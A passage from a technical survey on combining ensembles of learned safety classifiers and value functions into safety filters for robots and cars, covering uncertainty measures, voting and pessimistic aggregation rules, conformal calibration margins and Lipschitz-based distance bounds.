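When members contradict one another, *JUCAL* (2026) advises against taking the aleatoric part of the uncertainty literally, since members that disagree about the answer can't all be right about how noisy it is. The second ensemble's remaining 0.43 bits are therefore not a reliable measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and in practice the case counts as one of high epistemic uncertainty.

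*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that the variance of the probabilities also equals the members' average squared error minus the squared error of their average prediction. If the state in the second example is unsafe, the members' squared errors average 0.412 and the average prediction has a squared error of 0.25. The difference is 0.162, which is the variance. The difference would be the same if the state were safe. The variance therefore measures how much averaging reduces squared error, but it doesn't measure the error that remains.

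For small disagreements, variance and mutual information carry nearly the same information. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive an approximation that for two classes becomes

I ≈ V / (2q̄(1 − q̄))

in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. The variance can never exceed q̄(1 − q̄), so the formula measures it as a share of the largest value it could have. For the second ensemble it gives 0.47 bits instead of the exact 0.57, because the disagreement there is large.

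### Why spread is better measured on scores

The members of the third ensemble disagree about the score slightly more than those of the second, but their mutual information is about 80 times smaller. This is because the function that converts scores to probabilities is almost flat at high scores. Scores of 12 and 4 correspond to safety probabilities of 0.999994 and 0.982, which differ by less than 0.02.

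Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, recognised this problem when they built collision predictors for flying and driving robots. They computed the spread before the conversion, so that a confident average could not hide it. With s̄ for the mean score, σ for the standard deviation of the scores and λ for the chosen degree of caution, their cautious estimate is, with the sign reversed to make positive mean safe,

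p = 1/(1 + e^(−(s̄ − λσ)))

For the third ensemble, s̄ is 8 and σ is 2.83. The mean score alone gives an unsafe probability of 0.0003. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the score to 2.34 and raises the unsafe probability to about 0.09. Subtracting three lowers the score to −0.49 and raises the probability to about 0.62, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would intervene. Averaging the members' unsafe probabilities and adding three standard deviations of those probabilities would give only 0.025.

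With five members, the definition of the standard deviation affects the estimate. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M, the usual correction for small samples, raises σ from 2.83 to 3.16 and the estimate at two standard deviations from 0.09 to 0.16.

Toure and Stephens keep the probabilities but divide each class's variance by twice its mean probability, so a class no longer gets a low value just because it is rare. They tested this on nearly 40,000 photographs of the retina. Instead of an ensemble, they used one network that drew its weights at random 30 times per image. The most uncertain images went to a doctor, and they counted how often the network judged a severe case harmless among the rest. Averaged over all referral rates, their measure for the severe classes reduced this risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance measures. However, dividing by the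 mean removes only part of the saturation. The variances of the second and third ensembles in the table differ by a factor of about 3,300 before the division and 28 after it.

*Logit Disagreement* (2025) also measures disagreement on raw scores, to detect images unlike those in the training data. But members' raw scores can differ widely even on familiar, clearly safe states. On a safe training example, the cross-entropy loss is already tiny at a score of 4, so training does little to determine whether a member ends up at 4 or at 12. A filter that subtracts three standard deviations may therefore intervene unnecessarily in these states. Members with different architectures may also produce scores on different scales, which engineers need to align before comparing the scores.

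### Members that learn from their own predictions

A classifier that learns from fixed labels trains independently of the other ensemble members once its data and starting values are set. A safety value function learns partly from predictions, because the recursion computes the target for one state from the estimate for the next. Engineers therefore have to decide whether each member computes its targets from its own estimates or from those of other members.

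In the icy path example, the robot slides from position C to D whatever it does. If three members don't know how D ends, they might give it values of −1, 0 and 1. If each member uses its own estimate of D as the target for C, they also give C values of −1, 0 and 1, so they still disagree there. If they all use the average, every member's target for C is 0, and they no longer disagree at C even though they still don't know how D ends. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a similar result for a single model that represents its uncertainty as a bell curve. If the model fits an uncertain target by minimising the squared error, and treats its estimate and the target as independent, it ends up with no uncertainty.

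Many methods in reinforcement learning use a shared target that is deliberately pessimistic, such as the lowest estimate of any member or the mean minus one standard deviation. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that this can make the final estimates optimistic. They studied agents that learn from fixed recordings and estimate Q(s,a), the total discounted reward that follows action a in state s. With separate targets, member i learns from

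yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′,a′)

where r is the reward received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The standard deviation comes off only at the end, when the policy uses the estimates.

A pessimistic target can raise an estimate when a model extrapolates. Suppose a model fits a straight line through its targets at positions 1 and 2. Its prediction at position 3 is then twice the second target minus the first. Pessimism lowers the first target by 3, because the ensemble members disagree strongly there, and the second by 1. The prediction at position 3 therefore rises by 3 − 2 = 1. A network that extrapolates can likewise give some training examples negative weight, and lowering the targets of those examples raises its predictions elsewhere.

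Ghasemipour and colleagues prove this for infinitely wide networks. Let C be the matrix of weights with which the networks extrapolate from the recorded states and actions to the next ones. Repeated updates add up to B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, and dᵢ is the deviation of member i that comes from its starting values. With E for the average over members, the amounts subtracted from the estimates are

separate targets: √E[(B dᵢ)²]

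shared target: B √E[dᵢ²]

The first expression is the root of an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The second multiplies positive numbers by B, so it can be negative if B contains negative weights, and the penalty then becomes a bonus. In a test with linear models, this happened for at least one state and action in 221 of 1,000 random simulations.

In a toy problem, an agent moves steadily right along a line from −1 to 1, and the recordings omit the stretch between −0.33 and 0.33. Uncertainty should be low to the right of the gap, which the agent has already passed, and high to the left, where the agent still has to cross it. Ensemble members with separate targets reproduced this pattern. A safety classifier needs the same behaviour, since a familiar state can lead straight into unfamiliar ones. The shared pessimistic targets gave similar lower estimates here, so their flaw does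 not appear in every problem.

Separate targets did better than shared ones in harder tests, where a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze after learning from recordings of other trips. With 64 members and separate targets, the method scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two tasks in the largest maze, where 100 means that the robot always reaches the goal. The best earlier method scored 39.6 and 47.5. When the members shared a pessimistic target, the minimum of their estimates, the method failed completely with both 4 and 64 members, although the programs differed by only two lines of code. On simpler walking tasks, the shared target did as well as separate targets with four members. With 64 members, its performance dropped sharply in 7 of 12 settings, while performance with separate targets was unaffected.

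Larger ensembles helped mainly in the largest maze, where four members scored 46.8 and 58.2. But 64 separate networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network, whereas 64 heads on one shared body trained at 88% of the single network's speed. The heads did not give the same results as separate networks, and on the mazes they and two other weight-sharing designs, including BatchEnsemble, failed for most settings.

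These experiments concern sums of rewards rather than worst margins, so the formulas do not apply directly to a safety value function. The extrapolation problem should still carry over, because a network that learns safety values also extrapolates from its targets.

### When disagreement approximates a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian statistics gives epistemic uncertainty a precise meaning. A prior assigns a probability to every possible classifier before any data arrive. Updating the prior on the data produces a posterior, which gives more weight to classifiers that fit the data. If the ensemble's members were independent draws from this posterior, a large enough ensemble would measure the epistemic uncertainty correctly, given the prior.

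Osband and colleagues give a recipe that produces exactly such draws in a simple case. For each member, engineers do the following:

1. Add fresh random noise to the training targets, with the same variance as the noise in the data.
2. Draw a random set of weights from the prior.
3. Fit the noisy targets, with a penalty for moving away from the drawn weights.

The result is exact if the model is linear in its weights and both the noise and the prior are Gaussian. For neural networks, Osband and colleagues prefer a variant that adds a fixed random network to each member and trains only the rest. The sum is trained to fit the data, but the fixed networks still differ far from the data. Resampling doesn't help if the dataset contains no failures, because every resample then consists only of safe examples and all members may learn to return "safe" everywhere. Members with different fixed networks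 are less likely to agree on states that none of them has seen.

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, leave out the noise and keep only the penalty, a method they call anchoring. In the simple Gaussian case, if a single weight has prior variance v₀ and correct posterior variance v, its variance across the anchored members is v²/v₀. When the data have cut the correct variance to a tenth of its prior value, the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of the prior value, which is ten times too small. When the data carry no information about the weight, v equals v₀ and the ensemble's variance is exactly right. Anchoring is therefore most accurate for weights that matter only on unfamiliar inputs, which is where a safety classifier needs it. For real networks, Pearce and colleagues argue only that these conditions partly hold. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the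 Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) proposes another change to training that gives exact posterior draws, but only for infinitely wide networks.

Most ensembles use none of these modifications. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024) finds that such ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that their disagreement depends on the training procedure and can be too large as well as too small. In a linear model with more weights than examples, the variance of the predictions is proportional to α², where α is the scale of the random starting values, so doubling α quadruples the variance even if the data stay the same. The variance matches the posterior only if α equals the scale of the prior. In ensembles of 256 models, the measured variance matched the formula with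 a typical error of 1.9%.

Young also shows how disagreement can vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. Suppose half the cars in a fleet have a hidden brake fault that appears only on ice, and a classifier learns from the whole fleet's records. For a new car that has driven only on dry roads, the best prediction on ice is 0.5. Well-trained members will all predict 0.5, like the first ensemble in the table, so the uncertainty looks like chance. But one braking test on ice would settle the question for this car, while more driving on dry roads would not help. In Young's abstract version of this problem, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.37 nats throughout training, while the mutual information of eight networks fell from 0.23 nats after 10 steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

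Some researchers consider plain ensembles Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that these ensembles average over an exact posterior if the prior can be learned from the data. The best such prior puts all its weight on networks that fit the data as well as possible. These networks all fit equally well, so updating on the data doesn't change their weights, and the posterior equals the prior. The proof assumes that every training run finds the best possible fit.

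The two positions are compatible. Infinitely many priors are optimal in the sense of Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, and an ensemble uses one of them. Their theorem does not show which one gives the best uncertainty estimates, and they suggest that such a prior may be too strong. An ensemble can therefore be Bayesian in this sense and still have a spread whose size depends on the starting values. A standard deviation of 2.83 does not measure ignorance on a fixed scale, so engineers can interpret it only by comparing it with the same ensemble's spread on other states.

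## Combining the members' verdicts into one decision

A safety filter built on an ensemble needs a rule that turns the members' scores into one decision. Two filters with identical members can treat the same action differently if their rules differ.

### Seven rules for one action

Suppose five members score a proposed action at 6, 5, −0.5, −1 and −1.5, where positive means safe.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
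|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | allow |
| Weighted mean (weights 0.05, 0.05, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | −0.35 | stop |
| Majority vote | 2 safe, 3 unsafe | stop |
| Most pessimistic member | −1.5 | stop |
| Most optimistic member | 6 | allow |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −1.6 | stop |
| Two members first, all five if they disagree | depends on the two | either |

The mean allows the action because the high scores of two confident members outweigh three slightly negative scores. A vote counts only the sign of each score, so one member with an extremely high score can't decide the outcome, but a score of −0.1 counts as much as one of −10. For the weighted mean, engineers fit the weights on labelled data. This example assumes that the last three members have proved more reliable and weights them accordingly. The standard deviation is 3.2, and subtracting even half of it from the mean stops the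 action. Under the last rule, the action goes ahead if the filter checks the first and second members, because they agree. If it happens to check the first and third, they disagree, so all five members vote and the majority stops the action.

Some filters use a value between the mean prediction and the most pessimistic one. Ju and colleagues, whose critics predict falls by a four-legged robot, average only the lowest predictions. This average is called the conditional value at risk. In the example, averaging the lowest two scores gives −1.25.

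The decision can also be partial, reducing an action's weight instead of blocking the action. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compare the most pessimistic member's prediction of how much harm an action will lead to with a budget. If the prediction exceeds the budget by x, their filter multiplies the action's weight by e^(−x), so an excess of 2 leaves 14% of the weight.

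What a rule costs depends on how far the members' errors coincide. Suppose each member misses 10% of the unsafe actions and rejects 10% of the safe ones. If the errors are independent, the rates for five members are as follows:

| Rule | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single member | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Most pessimistic member | 0.001% | 41% |
| Most optimistic member | 41% | 0.001% |

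If all members make the same errors, every row shows 10% for both missed dangers and false alarms. Real ensembles fall between that case and the one in the table. The table can't give fixed error rates for the mean because they depend on the size of the scores. Subtracting more standard deviations from the mean reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms.

Every rule in the first table except the last requires running all members for every decision. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, measured how long this takes for safety critics that judge a robot arm's actions from camera images. An ensemble took 7 milliseconds per decision in simulation and 8.2 on a real robot, compared with 1 and 2.4 for a single critic. The simulated robot acted 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for all the computation behind each action. The ensemble fit within that limit but used about a third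 of it.

### Why voting complicates the correction of actions

A filter that corrects actions selects the permitted action closest to the proposed one. In many systems, the action u enters the equations of motion linearly, as a force does. The barrier condition is then a linear constraint on u, and finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for real-time control.

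A weighted average of linear constraints is again one linear constraint, so averaging keeps the problem simple. Voting does not. Let u be a steering command, with negative values for left and positive ones for right, and suppose the nominal policy proposes to drive straight on (u = 0). Three members score the command as follows:

- Member A: −1 − u, which permits only a left turn of at least 1
- Member B: u − 1, which permits only a right turn of at least 1
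- Member C: u + 5, which permits everything except a sharp left turn

The average score is (u + 3)/3, so averaging permits any u above −3, including driving straight on, which A and B both reject. Requiring all three to approve leaves no permitted action. A majority vote permits u between −5 and −1 or above 1, which means passing the obstacle on either side.

The majority's answer is the sensible one here, but it consists of two separate ranges, which a quadratic program can't handle. The filter also has to choose which members to satisfy, which makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program. With thirty members, there are 145 million ways to pick a bare majority of 16. Tabbara and Sibai consider such programs unsuitable for real-time use. As a shortcut, they suggest that when the majority rejects the proposed action, the filter should keep only the constraints of the members that rejected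 it. In the steering example, those members are A and B, and no command satisfies both.

Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, found a way to require that at least r of p barrier functions stay positive while keeping the quadratic program. Setting r to p gives the most pessimistic rule, setting it to 1 gives the most optimistic, and a majority lies in between. Their method takes the r-th largest value as a pivot h. With a rate constant of 1 per second, the value hₖ of function k may fall by at most

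h + |hₖ − h| per second

Suppose five members score the current state at 6, 5, 1, −1 and −2, and at least three scores must stay positive. The pivot is the third-highest score, 1, so that score may fall by at most 1 per second, and this limit shrinks as the score approaches zero. The two negative scores may keep falling by up to 3 and 4 per second, respectively, whereas the ordinary barrier condition would require them to rise. The method needs only one linear constraint per member, five in this case, regardless of how many majorities are possible.

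However, the filter may exclude some actions a vote would permit, because even outvoted members still limit how fast their scores can fall. There may also be no action that satisfies all the constraints, and Ong and colleagues leave a full account of when this happens to future work. *Steering with Contingencies* (Lishkova, Ong and colleagues, 2026) adds a variable that loosens the constraints on functions the system can do without, and uses it to keep at least r of p landing sites within reach. Both papers demonstrate the method on tasks such as patrolling and landing rather than on ensembles of learned classifiers.

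### Thirty classifiers on simulated accidents

Tabbara and Sibai ran an early test of these rules on driving images in 2024. They used DeepAccident, a set of 57,000 annotated frames that a driving simulator produced from real accident reports. Six cameras on the car supply the images, and the action is the car's velocity.

The labels mark the first frame of a collision and all later frames as unsafe states. They mark the five frames before the collision as safe states with unsafe actions, and everything else as safe. The state labels therefore mark the failure set rather than the unsafe set, and an unsafe action label means that a collision follows within five frames.

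Each classifier consists of a pretrained image encoder, which stays fixed, and a small trained network on top. One encoder, CLIP, had learned from images and captions on the internet, and the other, VC1, from first-person video and robotics data. Tabbara and Sibai combined each encoder with three training methods:

- In-distribution barrier functions (iDBF) learn how actions change the image features and fit a barrier function to them.
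- SABLAS does the same but corrects for the gap between the learned and the true dynamics.
- Discriminating hyperplanes (DH) skip the barrier function and learn the linear constraint on the action directly.

Five training runs for each of the six combinations produced thirty members. The table gives the share of safe and unsafe actions that different classifiers recognised.

| Classifier | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
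|---|---|---|
| Single member (SABLAS, VC1), average of five | 74.29% | 67.06% |
| Majority vote of those five | 75.23% | 68.75% |
| Deeper single model (SABLAS, VC1), average | 82.25% | 57.45% |
| Weighted mean of ten (SABLAS and iDBF, VC1) | 79.08% | 72.01% |
| Mean of all thirty | 90.47% | 53.53% |
| Majority vote of all thirty | 76.99% | 80.98% |

A vote among five members of the same kind gained only one or two percentage points. The vote of all thirty gained much more on unsafe actions, which suggests that the variety of encoders and training methods mattered more than the number of members. It also beat the deeper single models, which had about eight times as many parameters as a member. But those models used one encoder and one training method, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of voting from that of a second encoder. Their accuracy also varied between training runs, with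 standard deviations of 12 and 15 points, while the figures for the vote come from a single ensemble.

The thirty members detected 54% of the unsafe actions when the filter averaged their scores and 81% when it counted votes. Part of this difference may come from the threshold, which was zero for every rule. With a stricter threshold, averaging would have detected more unsafe actions but also rejected more safe ones. The vote was also biased towards rejecting actions, because ties counted as unsafe and the ten DH members judged 65 to 72% of the safe actions unsafe. When all ten voted against an action, five more votes were enough to reject it. A fair comparison would set each rule's threshold so that all have the same rate of false alarms.

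The members' errors were far from independent. On average, a member recognised 69% of the unsafe actions, and the majority vote of all thirty recognised 81%. With the same individual accuracies but independent errors, the vote would have recognised about 99%. Most of the vote's errors on unsafe actions must therefore come from many members misjudging the same actions.

These accuracies are too low for a filter to work alone. If one action in a thousand is unsafe, the vote wrongly flags about 230 of every thousand actions and misses one in five of the unsafe ones.

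To test the ensembles on unfamiliar data, Tabbara and Sibai trained fourteen VC1 models on four simulated towns and tested them on three others. They measured how much combining the models lowered the loss relative to the average member:

| Training method and rule | Familiar towns | Unseen towns |
|---|---|---|
| SABLAS, majority vote | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| SABLAS, mean | 23.1% | 23.0% |
| iDBF, majority vote | 2.4% | 0.9% |
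| iDBF, mean | 12.9% | 8.3% |

In unseen towns, the ensembles' advantage over their average member shrank but did not disappear. This comparison doesn't show how accurate the ensembles were there, because the average member may have become much worse too. Tabbara and Sibai note that the accidents followed similar patterns in all the towns, which makes this a mild test.

Another rule asks two members first and calls a vote of all thirty only if the two disagree. With two all-round members, the filter needed the vote in 21.67% of cases and recognised 77.59% of safe and 75.75% of unsafe actions. With one member that was good at recognising safe actions and one that was good at recognising unsafe ones, it needed the vote in 58.92% of cases, for similar accuracy (76.37% and 76.88%). The first pair cut the average number of networks per decision from thirty to about eight. This saves energy but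 does not shorten the longest response time, so the hardware must still be fast enough to run all thirty when the pair disagrees. The rule recognised about five percentage points fewer unsafe actions than the full vote, because nothing checks the pair when both members make the same mistake.

### Conformal prediction

None of these rules says how far below zero a score could really be. Conformal prediction supplies such a margin from held-out data. As Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) recount in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the theory over several decades. For a predictor of safety values, the procedure is as follows:

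1. Take n states that the predictor has not trained on, and measure by how much it overestimated safety in each. Count an underestimate as an error of 0.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and take the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Subtract this error from every new prediction to get a lower bound.

Suppose nine states give errors of 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6, and α is 0.2. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 0.9. A predicted value of 1.5 then has a lower bound of 0.6, so the nominal policy may continue. A predicted value of 0.7 has a lower bound of −0.2, so the filter intervenes.

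The argument for this does not depend on how the predictor works. If the new state's error and the nine old errors are equally likely to fall in any order, the new error has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest of the ten, in which case the margin covers it. This condition is called exchangeability. Successive states of one drive violate it because they resemble each other, so engineers calibrate on one state per drive or on whole drives. The robot experiments in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* use whole trajectories and score each one by the highest predicted probability of a spill along it.

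Smaller miss rates require more data. With nine states and an α of 0.05, the rank would be 10, but there are only nine errors to rank. Mootz and colleagues calibrate their filter for a ball-in-a-maze task using only hazardous actions, so that α limits the share of hazards the filter misses. This takes at least 1/α − 1 held-out hazards, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5% and 99 for 1%. These may be hard to collect in a system that rarely fails. Mootz and colleagues also point out that rejecting a hazardous action helps only if the fallback policy then keeps the system safe.

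The guarantee averages over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a margin that is too small. With nine states per set and an α of 0.2, about 7% of calibration sets produce a margin that covers fewer than 60% of new states. With 10,000 states, the coverage almost always lies within one percentage point of the target. The guarantee also averages over all the states the system meets. Suppose 5% of the states are icy and the predictor overestimates safety in all of them but nowhere else. With an α of 0.1, the margin is then almost certainly zero, so the filter gets no protection on ice even though the guarantee holds. Angelopoulos and Bates cite a proof that, for arbitrary continuous data, no such method can guarantee its coverage for each individual input.

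### Five safety value functions on a highway

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) combined conformal prediction with an ensemble in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*. In their simulation, a car has to overtake a slower one while another approaches from the opposite direction. The nominal policy drives forward without avoiding either car. Tabbara et al. trained five safety value functions, which estimate the worst future safety margin, from different random starting values, each with its own fallback policy.

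Calibration used one state from each of 10,000 drives. From each state, a member's fallback policy was run, and the worst margin it achieved was compared with the member's prediction. This gave each member its own margin of error, which was subtracted from its predictions. At every step, the filter predicts the state that the nominal action would lead to and computes five lower bounds for it. If at least one bound is positive, the nominal policy continues. Otherwise, the filter switches to the fallback policy with the highest bound.

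This rule follows the most optimistic member. At an α of 0.06, the five members' margins were 1.61, 2.37, 0.87, 1.04 and 1.16. If every member predicted a value of 1.1 for the next state, subtracting the margins would give bounds of −0.51, −1.27, 0.23, 0.06 and −0.06. The car would continue even though three of the five bounds are negative, because the highest bound is positive.

The filter can be justified in relying on the highest of the five bounds because each value describes what one particular fallback policy can achieve, and the car needs only one policy that works. If a single bound is positive and correct, the next state is safe, whatever the other members predict. However, the highest bound is also the one most likely to be too high. Each bound may be wrong in 6% of states. If the errors were independent, at least one bound would be wrong in 27% of states, and in the worst case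 it could be 30%. To keep the chance that any bound is wrong at 6%, engineers would have to calibrate each member to a 1.2% error rate.

Tabbara and colleagues tested each filter in 50 drives and counted the drives in which the car collided or left the road.

| Filter | Margin of error | Drives with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (nominal policy) | – | 23 (46%) |
| Member 1 | 1.61 | 4 (8%) |
| Member 2 | 2.37 | 11 (22%) |
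| Member 3 | 0.87 | 1 (2%) |
| Member 4 | 1.04 | 2 (4%) |
| Member 5 | 1.16 | 3 (6%) |
| Ensemble, choosing a fallback policy at every step | – | 2 (4%) |
| Ensemble, keeping the first fallback policy chosen | – | 3 (6%) |

The member with the largest margin, which should have been the most cautious, had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to its fallback policy taking over far from any danger, in states that were rare in its training. A large margin also means that the member often overestimated what its own policy could achieve, so a simpler explanation may be that the policy was poor.

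The ensemble performed only as well as its second-best member. Its practical benefit would be that engineers don't have to know in advance which member is bad. This benefit is uncertain with so few members, because an ensemble of only members 1 and 2 had violations in 12% of drives, compared with 8% for member 1 alone.

Fifty drives per filter are too few to distinguish most of these filters. At 95% confidence, two violations in 50 drives are compatible with a true rate between 0.5% and 14%, one violation with 0.05% to 11%, and four with 2% to 19%. The results do show that the ensemble is safer than the nominal policy, and they make it likely that it is safer than member 2. Distinguishing a true rate of 4% from one of 8%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 550 drives per filter. Distinguishing 2% from 4% would take more than 1,100.

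### How a calibrated margin can lose its guarantee

The calibration drives used a filter that switched when the predicted value reached zero. The final filter first subtracts a margin from this value, so it switches earlier and the car reaches different states. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration states are therefore not exchangeable with the ones the car meets, and that the 94% guarantee for each bound no longer follows.

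Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the problem as circular. The margin determines the controller, the controller determines which states the system visits, and the errors in those states determine the margin. They construct a case with severe consequences. A system must keep its position x at or above zero. In the model, a positive action u increases x, but in reality it decreases x. The calibration runs all use the same negative action, which moves the system away from the boundary, so every run is safe. The calibrated margin r correctly covers the model's error in those runs.

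The filter then uses the model to choose actions. Near the boundary, it requires u to be at least r, because the model predicts that this will push the system back to safety. This actually pushes the system over the boundary, and a larger margin pushes it over faster. The margin covered the errors under the old policy, but it isn't guaranteed to cover those under the new one.

Other road users can cause a similar shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers agents that react to one another, so a car that becomes more cautious changes how other road users behave. One remedy is to recalibrate after every policy change and limit the size of each change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) assumes that a policy change can increase the prediction error by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the change, and widens the margin by that amount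 before using the new policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply the same idea to barrier functions. The guarantee depends on knowing the multiple.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the margin while the system runs. After each step, their filter checks whether the value function's prediction for that step exceeded the updated estimate by more than the margin. With a target error rate α and a learning rate λ, the working miss rate changes by

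αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. In their driving test, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so an error lowered αₜ by 0.04 and a correct step raised it by 0.01. A lower αₜ means a wider margin. The two changes balance when one step in five is an error, whatever the distribution of states.

This guarantee holds only in the long run. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the average error rate over T steps can differ from the target by up to 17/T. That is about 3 percentage points after 600 steps, but after 20 steps almost any error rate is possible. In a simulated car task with 1,000 steps per run, the method with an α of 0.1 reduced the number of unsafe steps from 140 to 20 compared with a fixed threshold, but it also reduced the goals reached per run from 1.16 to 0.8. An "unsafe" step here is one where the learned value function was negative. The same function was used to control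 the filter and to measure its success, and the figures don't show how many collisions the method prevented.

In their highway study, Tabbara and colleagues deal with the shift by adding a second guarantee, which applies to whole drives. They fix the finished filter, run N new drives from random starting points and count the number k that end in failure. The probability that a further drive is safe then follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Since the drives come from the filter that will be used, the margin can no longer cause a shift. With 2 failures in 50 drives, the distribution has a mean of 94%, and 5% of it lies below 88%. Even with no failures in 50 drives, 5% of the distribution lies below 94%.

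The proof chooses α after counting the failures, which conformal prediction doesn't strictly permit. The resulting limits are still valid because they equal the standard exact confidence limits for a proportion. They apply only to the same filter, traffic and range of starting points. This guarantee would be equally valid for a single classifier, because it doesn't use the members' disagreement.

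### Does disagreement predict error?

The study of accident images and the highway study both measure whether combining members improves the results. A monitor needs a warning about the errors that remain after combining, and neither study tests whether disagreement between members provides one. Combining removes errors that members don't share, so if the remaining errors are mostly shared, an ensemble can be more accurate than its members and still show no disagreement when it is wrong.

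The data from both studies could have shown whether members disagree more when the ensemble is wrong. The vote of thirty missed 19% of the unsafe actions. Disagreement would have flagged most of these misses if the votes were typically as close as 16 to 14, but not if they were typically 28 to 2. Tabbara and Sibai could also have tested this directly with the rule that consults two members first, by reporting how often the pair was wrong when it agreed. For the highway, the equivalent test would be to check whether the five bounds differed more than usual before the ensemble's two violations.

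Shithil and Liu evaluated the uncertainty estimates of an ensemble of safety critics on a real robot arm that plugs in a USB connector. They used AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In this setting, it usually means the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. The ensemble scored 0.88 in familiar scenes and 0.89 in scenes with distracting objects and different cable layouts, although the second figure may measure how well uncertainty identifies unfamiliar scenes rather than errors.

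The ensemble's confidence was less useful as a direct estimate of its accuracy, differing from the actual accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points in familiar scenes and 30 in changed ones. An engineer could therefore use the ensemble to rank cases by how doubtful they are, but would need labelled data to choose a cutoff. The ensemble also detected only 43% of the unsafe runs in changed scenes, compared with 82% in familiar ones. A single critic detected 51% in the changed scenes.

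The same experiments suggest that a filter should consider uncertainty separately from risk. Shithil and Liu propose a filter that intervenes if either the predicted risk or the uncertainty exceeds its own threshold. On the USB task, this reduced the number of unsafe events during training to 15, from 32 with a filter that used risk alone. Over three tasks, the number fell by 23.5%. The uncertainty came from a network that estimates its own uncertainty in a single pass. Shithil and Liu did not test the rule using an ensemble's disagreement as the measure of uncertainty.

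## Reading a classifier's output as a distance to the unsafe set

A safety score has no unit, so a state that scores 6 is not necessarily twice as far from the unsafe set as one that scores 3, though both count as safe. To find out how far a robot arm can drift before it spills something, engineers have to convert the score into a distance, and the conversion depends on how steeply the score changes as the arm moves.

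### From score to distance

For a linear classifier the conversion is exact. Such a classifier computes s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per input variable, and b is a constant. Moving one unit straight towards the boundary changes the score by ‖w‖, the length of w. The distance to the boundary is therefore

|s(x)| / ‖w‖

*Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization* (2021) uses this formula to measure the robustness of single neurons. If w is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an input with a score of 10 is 10/5 = 2 units from the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 100 but doesn't move the boundary.

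The slope of a neural network varies from place to place, so engineers can only estimate or bound the distance. The estimate uses the gradient ∇s(x), whose length is the slope at the input itself:

|s(x)| / ‖∇s(x)‖

Dividing the score s(x) by its slope at x estimates the distance to the boundary, assuming that the slope stays the same all the way there. A lower bound on the distance uses the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope anywhere. The score can change by at most L times the distance moved, and it has to reach 0 at the boundary, so the boundary is at least |s(x)|/L away. With a score of 6 and an L of 3, the boundary is at least 2 units away.

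The estimate and the lower bound can differ widely. Suppose the score is 6 tanh(x), which rises steeply at the boundary, x = 0, and then levels off just below 6. At x = 3, the actual distance to the boundary is 3 units and the score is 5.97. Dividing the score by the slope at that point, 0.059, gives an estimate of 101 units. Dividing it by the steepest slope, 6, gives a lower bound of 1 unit.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to obtain the Lipschitz constant L. The product of the constants of a network's layers is an upper limit on L, but it is usually far too high. For ten layers with a constant of 3 each, the product is 59,049, so a score of 6 guarantees a distance of only 0.0001. Underestimating L is worse because it makes the guaranteed distance too large. A common method for finding a layer's constant approaches the correct value from below, so stopping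 it early has this effect.

A high score does not by itself guarantee a stable verdict. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary image classifier whose winning class led by 10.2 points, yet changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 in pixel space erased that lead. For a network with a known L of 1, the verdict on the same image was guaranteed not to change up to a distance of 0.24. Brau and colleagues stress that such a guarantee covers a verdict's stability, not its correctness. If a classifier wrongly calls a state safe, the guarantee only means that it also calls the neighbouring states safe.

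### Distance, time and probability

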